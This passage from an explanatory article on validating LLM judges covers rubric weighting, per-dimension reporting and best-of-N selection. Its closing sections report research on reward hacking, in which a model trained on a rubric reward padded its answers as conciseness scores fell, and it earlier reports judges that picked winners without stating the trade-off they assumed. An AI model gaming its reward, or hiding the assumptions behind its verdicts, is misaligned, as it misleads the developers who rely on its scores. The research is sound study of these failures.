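Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets, and the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of five prompting techniques for each LLM, they passed in 95, though having five chances to pass may account for part of the increase. About 100 items were often enough, but many of the LLMs that passed raised agreement, and it takes fewer items to show that a judge isn't worse when it is actually better. Omar and colleagues don't test for equivalence because that would reject an LLM for agreeing with people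 too well.

Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because a margin of 0.17 would let the new judge pass on coherence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* counts two judges as at parity if the 90% interval for their difference in accuracy lies within five percentage points of zero. The paper acknowledges that this margin was chosen after the results were known, and it also lists the smallest margin each comparison would support, so readers can apply their own.

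### Trade-offs that nobody declared

The old and new judges each win on some dimensions, so the choice depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Ranking the judges by their mean score assumes equal weights, often without saying so. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied the same omission in verdicts on texts in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two options and mentions the cost, while response B picks one option and keeps to twelve words. With weights of 0.35 on each of A's two advantages and 0.15 on each of B's, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. If the rubric gives no weights, neither verdict follows from it. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a judge picking a winner anyway without stating the assumption this requires.

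To separate this problem from misreading the texts, they gave six open-weight models a list showing which response was better on each of five criteria. They told the models to name a winner only if one response dominated the other, and not to choose by majority vote across the criteria. All six were right every time one response dominated or the two were equal. But they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases where the criteria conflicted. In the 577 instances where a model chose the same response in both orders, it always chose the one that won on more criteria.

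Reasoning nearly eliminated these errors. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, read the actual responses. It named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs when the prompt stated the rule, but named one in 176 of them when the prompt left the trade-off open. In 119 of those 176, it didn't state the trade-off it had assumed.

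A judge given an explicit rule can still disagree with people, because it can apply the rule correctly to the wrong scores. Pan and colleagues also used 23 pairs of responses where four people agreed which response was better on each criterion, and different criteria favoured different responses. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers, each time because its own scores showed no conflict. Judges may also miss conflicts more often when they score all criteria in one pass. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for judges of images and text, found that doing so made nearly every model less sensitive to trade-offs.

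People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. If every dimension must have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40, the new judge leads by 0.008 to 0.052 in the weighted mean, so it wins under every permitted weighting (although a lead of 0.008 could easily be noise). If the weights may run from 0.10 to 0.50, the difference runs from −0.018 to 0.078, so neither judge wins under every permitted weighting. The report should then say that the choice depends on how much coherence matters.

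Pan and colleagues tried the range from 0.20 to 0.40 on human comparisons of chatbots with four criteria. This raised the share of comparisons with a verdict from 78.0% under dominance alone to 80.5%. But the extra verdicts contradicted people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts from dominance alone. Declaring the weights makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to check that the resulting choices match what people want.

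### A different judge for each dimension

The team could avoid the trade-off by keeping the old judge for coherence and using the new one for everything else. This combination has a mean of 0.56 and does at least as well as either judge on every dimension.

This arrangement needs no extra calls if the judges already score each dimension in a separate call. If each judge normally scores all four dimensions in one call, the team has to pay for two calls per text. Judges also differ in price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, judged nine datasets for about six cents, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much. Yet Jev was significantly less accurate than the LLM judges in only 4 of 27 comparisons, so a team might pay for an expensive judge only on the dimensions where it is clearly better.

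Using several judges has other drawbacks. The team must validate each one and repeat the check whenever a provider updates a model. The judges' scales may also differ, so a text that gets a 3 for coherence from a harsh judge and a 4 for relevance from a lenient one isn't necessarily weaker on coherence.

Choosing the judge with the highest correlation on each dimension also tends to overstate how good the chosen judges are, because luck affects which one comes out highest. If two judges were equally good and the difference between their correlations had a standard error of 0.031, the higher correlation would overstate the true one by about 0.012 on average. This bias grows with the number of candidate judges, and testing the final combination of judges on new texts removes it.

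Before adding a second judge, a team should also check whether it can cheaply improve the one it has. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that adding a one-sentence criterion to the prompt and combining several samples from the same model raised accuracy by up to 13.5 percentage points, to 85.8%, at 1.3 times the cost. This worked better than sending uncertain cases to another model. The study didn't test assigning different quality dimensions to different judges, so a separate judge for coherence could still be worth the cost.

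### One headline number or a full profile

A single number is easy to remember and lets readers rank twenty judges quickly. It is also less noisy than a score on one dimension. In the invented comparison, the difference on one dimension has a standard error of about 0.03. If the errors on the four dimensions were independent, the difference between the means would have a standard error of 0.016.

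A profile also gives researchers more chances to pick a favourable result and emphasise it in the abstract. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%. Reporting a single number prevents this only if researchers choose the measure in advance. Otherwise, they could calculate all four kinds of overall agreement and report the best.

Results by dimension can show that a judge is suitable for part of a job. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared LLM judges with people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges agreed well with people on criteria about causes and suggested actions, but less well on brevity, where they passed about 90% of the explanations. A developer could use the judges for causes and suggested actions and leave brevity to people, although 24 explanations is a small sample for making that decision.

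Even the correlation on one dimension is an average over easy and difficult texts. In the ratings of software changes, He and colleagues found that the six raters' scores differed by two points or more on a scale from 0 to 4 for nearly half of the descriptions. They recommend reporting both a summary number and results for each level of human agreement.

The same compromise works for quality dimensions. Researchers can name one headline number before the test and publish the results for every dimension, however they turn out. The headline number is enough for a first ranking, but anyone choosing a judge for a particular job needs the results by dimension.

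Sometimes a judge that does well overall also does well on each dimension. *DiscoX* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 200 long expert texts for translation between Chinese and English, and a judge called Metric-S, which uses separate prompts for accuracy, fluency and appropriateness (whether the translation keeps the style, tone and cultural references). Another prompt removes duplicate errors, so that one omitted sentence isn't penalised on all three dimensions. On this benchmark, Metric-S agreed with human experts about which translation or system was better 70.3% of the time, compared with 34.7% for XCOMET-QE, an established metric. Experts also checked 250 of its assessments on each dimension and found 98.4% correct for accuracy, 95.2% for fluency and 96.4% for appropriateness.

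Metric-S's higher overall agreement with human judgements did not come with an obvious failure on any dimension. But this check is weaker than per-dimension correlations, because the experts were reviewing the judge's answers and may have been inclined to accept them. There are also no per-dimension figures for a rival judge, so we can't tell from these results whether Metric-S is the best choice for fluency.

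Overall agreement with the experts also depended heavily on the weights. Metric-S gives 60 points for accuracy and 20 each for fluency and appropriateness. With equal weights, its overall agreement fell to 48.2%, below the 62.5% it reached on accuracy alone. Per-dimension assessments that experts consider correct can therefore produce a poor overall verdict.

### When the judge selects or trains other models

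Developers often generate several candidate answers and keep the one a judge scores highest, a method called best-of-N selection. If scores and qualities are roughly normal, selection raises a quality by about

r × m_N

standard deviations. Here r is the correlation between the judge's score and that quality among answers to the same prompt, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16). With r = 0.5, the chosen one of 16 answers is 0.88 standard deviations more coherent than average. With r = 0.1 the gain is only 0.18, and with r = −0.1 the chosen answer is less coherent than average by the same amount. Adding more candidates then makes coherence worse.

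Selecting from a group is also harder than judging pairs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of AI research agents were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified answer from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. If a judge is right in 80% of pairs and its errors are independent, it will rank the good answer above all five alternatives only 33% of the time. Real errors overlap, so the drop is smaller in practice.

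Training pushes a model much harder towards whatever the judge rewards. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on chat prompts, each with a rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that an LLM judge marked as met. The total reward kept rising during training while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell. From step 400 to step 600, the average answer became 38% longer. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat prompts, peaked at 70.8% but averaged 67.4% over those last 200 steps.

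Xia and colleagues attribute this to dimensions with many or heavily weighted criteria dominating the reward. Suppose a rubric has eight points for helpfulness and one for conciseness. A short answer that earns five helpfulness points and the conciseness point scores 6/9. If the model pads the answer, it might earn seven points for helpfulness and none for conciseness. The score rises to 7/9, so training encourages padding.

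Giving every dimension equal weight made the result worse, with an average win rate of 64.8% over the last 200 steps. A dimension with one criterion can only score 0 or 1, while one with eight criteria can score in steps of one eighth, so the dimension with the wider spread dominates the average. Xia and colleagues therefore standardised each dimension's scores across answers to the same prompt before averaging them, which raised the win rate to 72.5%. Answers were 13% shorter at step 600, although they still grew by 37% over the last 200 steps.

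This experiment changed the weights in the reward, not the judge's accuracy. But a dimension that the judge measures badly should suffer in a similar way, because only part of its score rewards the intended quality. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the effect with a fixed amount of effort that an AI system divides among qualities. If a quality has true importance w and weight r in the evaluation, the system treats its importance as

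λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ is the degree to which the evaluation, and not the designer's real goal, drives the system's behaviour. With λ = 0.8, a quality with half its proper weight in the evaluation counts for 60% of its true importance, and one that the evaluation omits counts for 20%. Wang and Huang prove that the omitted qualities never get more effort than they would under the ideal division, and usually get less. The proof doesn't imply that these qualities must decline during training, since a system can improve on everything by less than it should. The fall in conciseness shows that an outright decline can happen.

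Agreement with reference labels doesn't show which judge is best for training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B judge answers with either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10 for each criterion. The ratings matched labels from three stronger models less often than the verdicts did in all four settings, but training with the ratings gave better results in seven of eight comparisons. Some of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. Finer ratings produce fewer ties, and this training method learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt. A developer who needs a judge for training should therefore train a small model with each candidate judge, then have people or an independent judge rate the results on every dimension.
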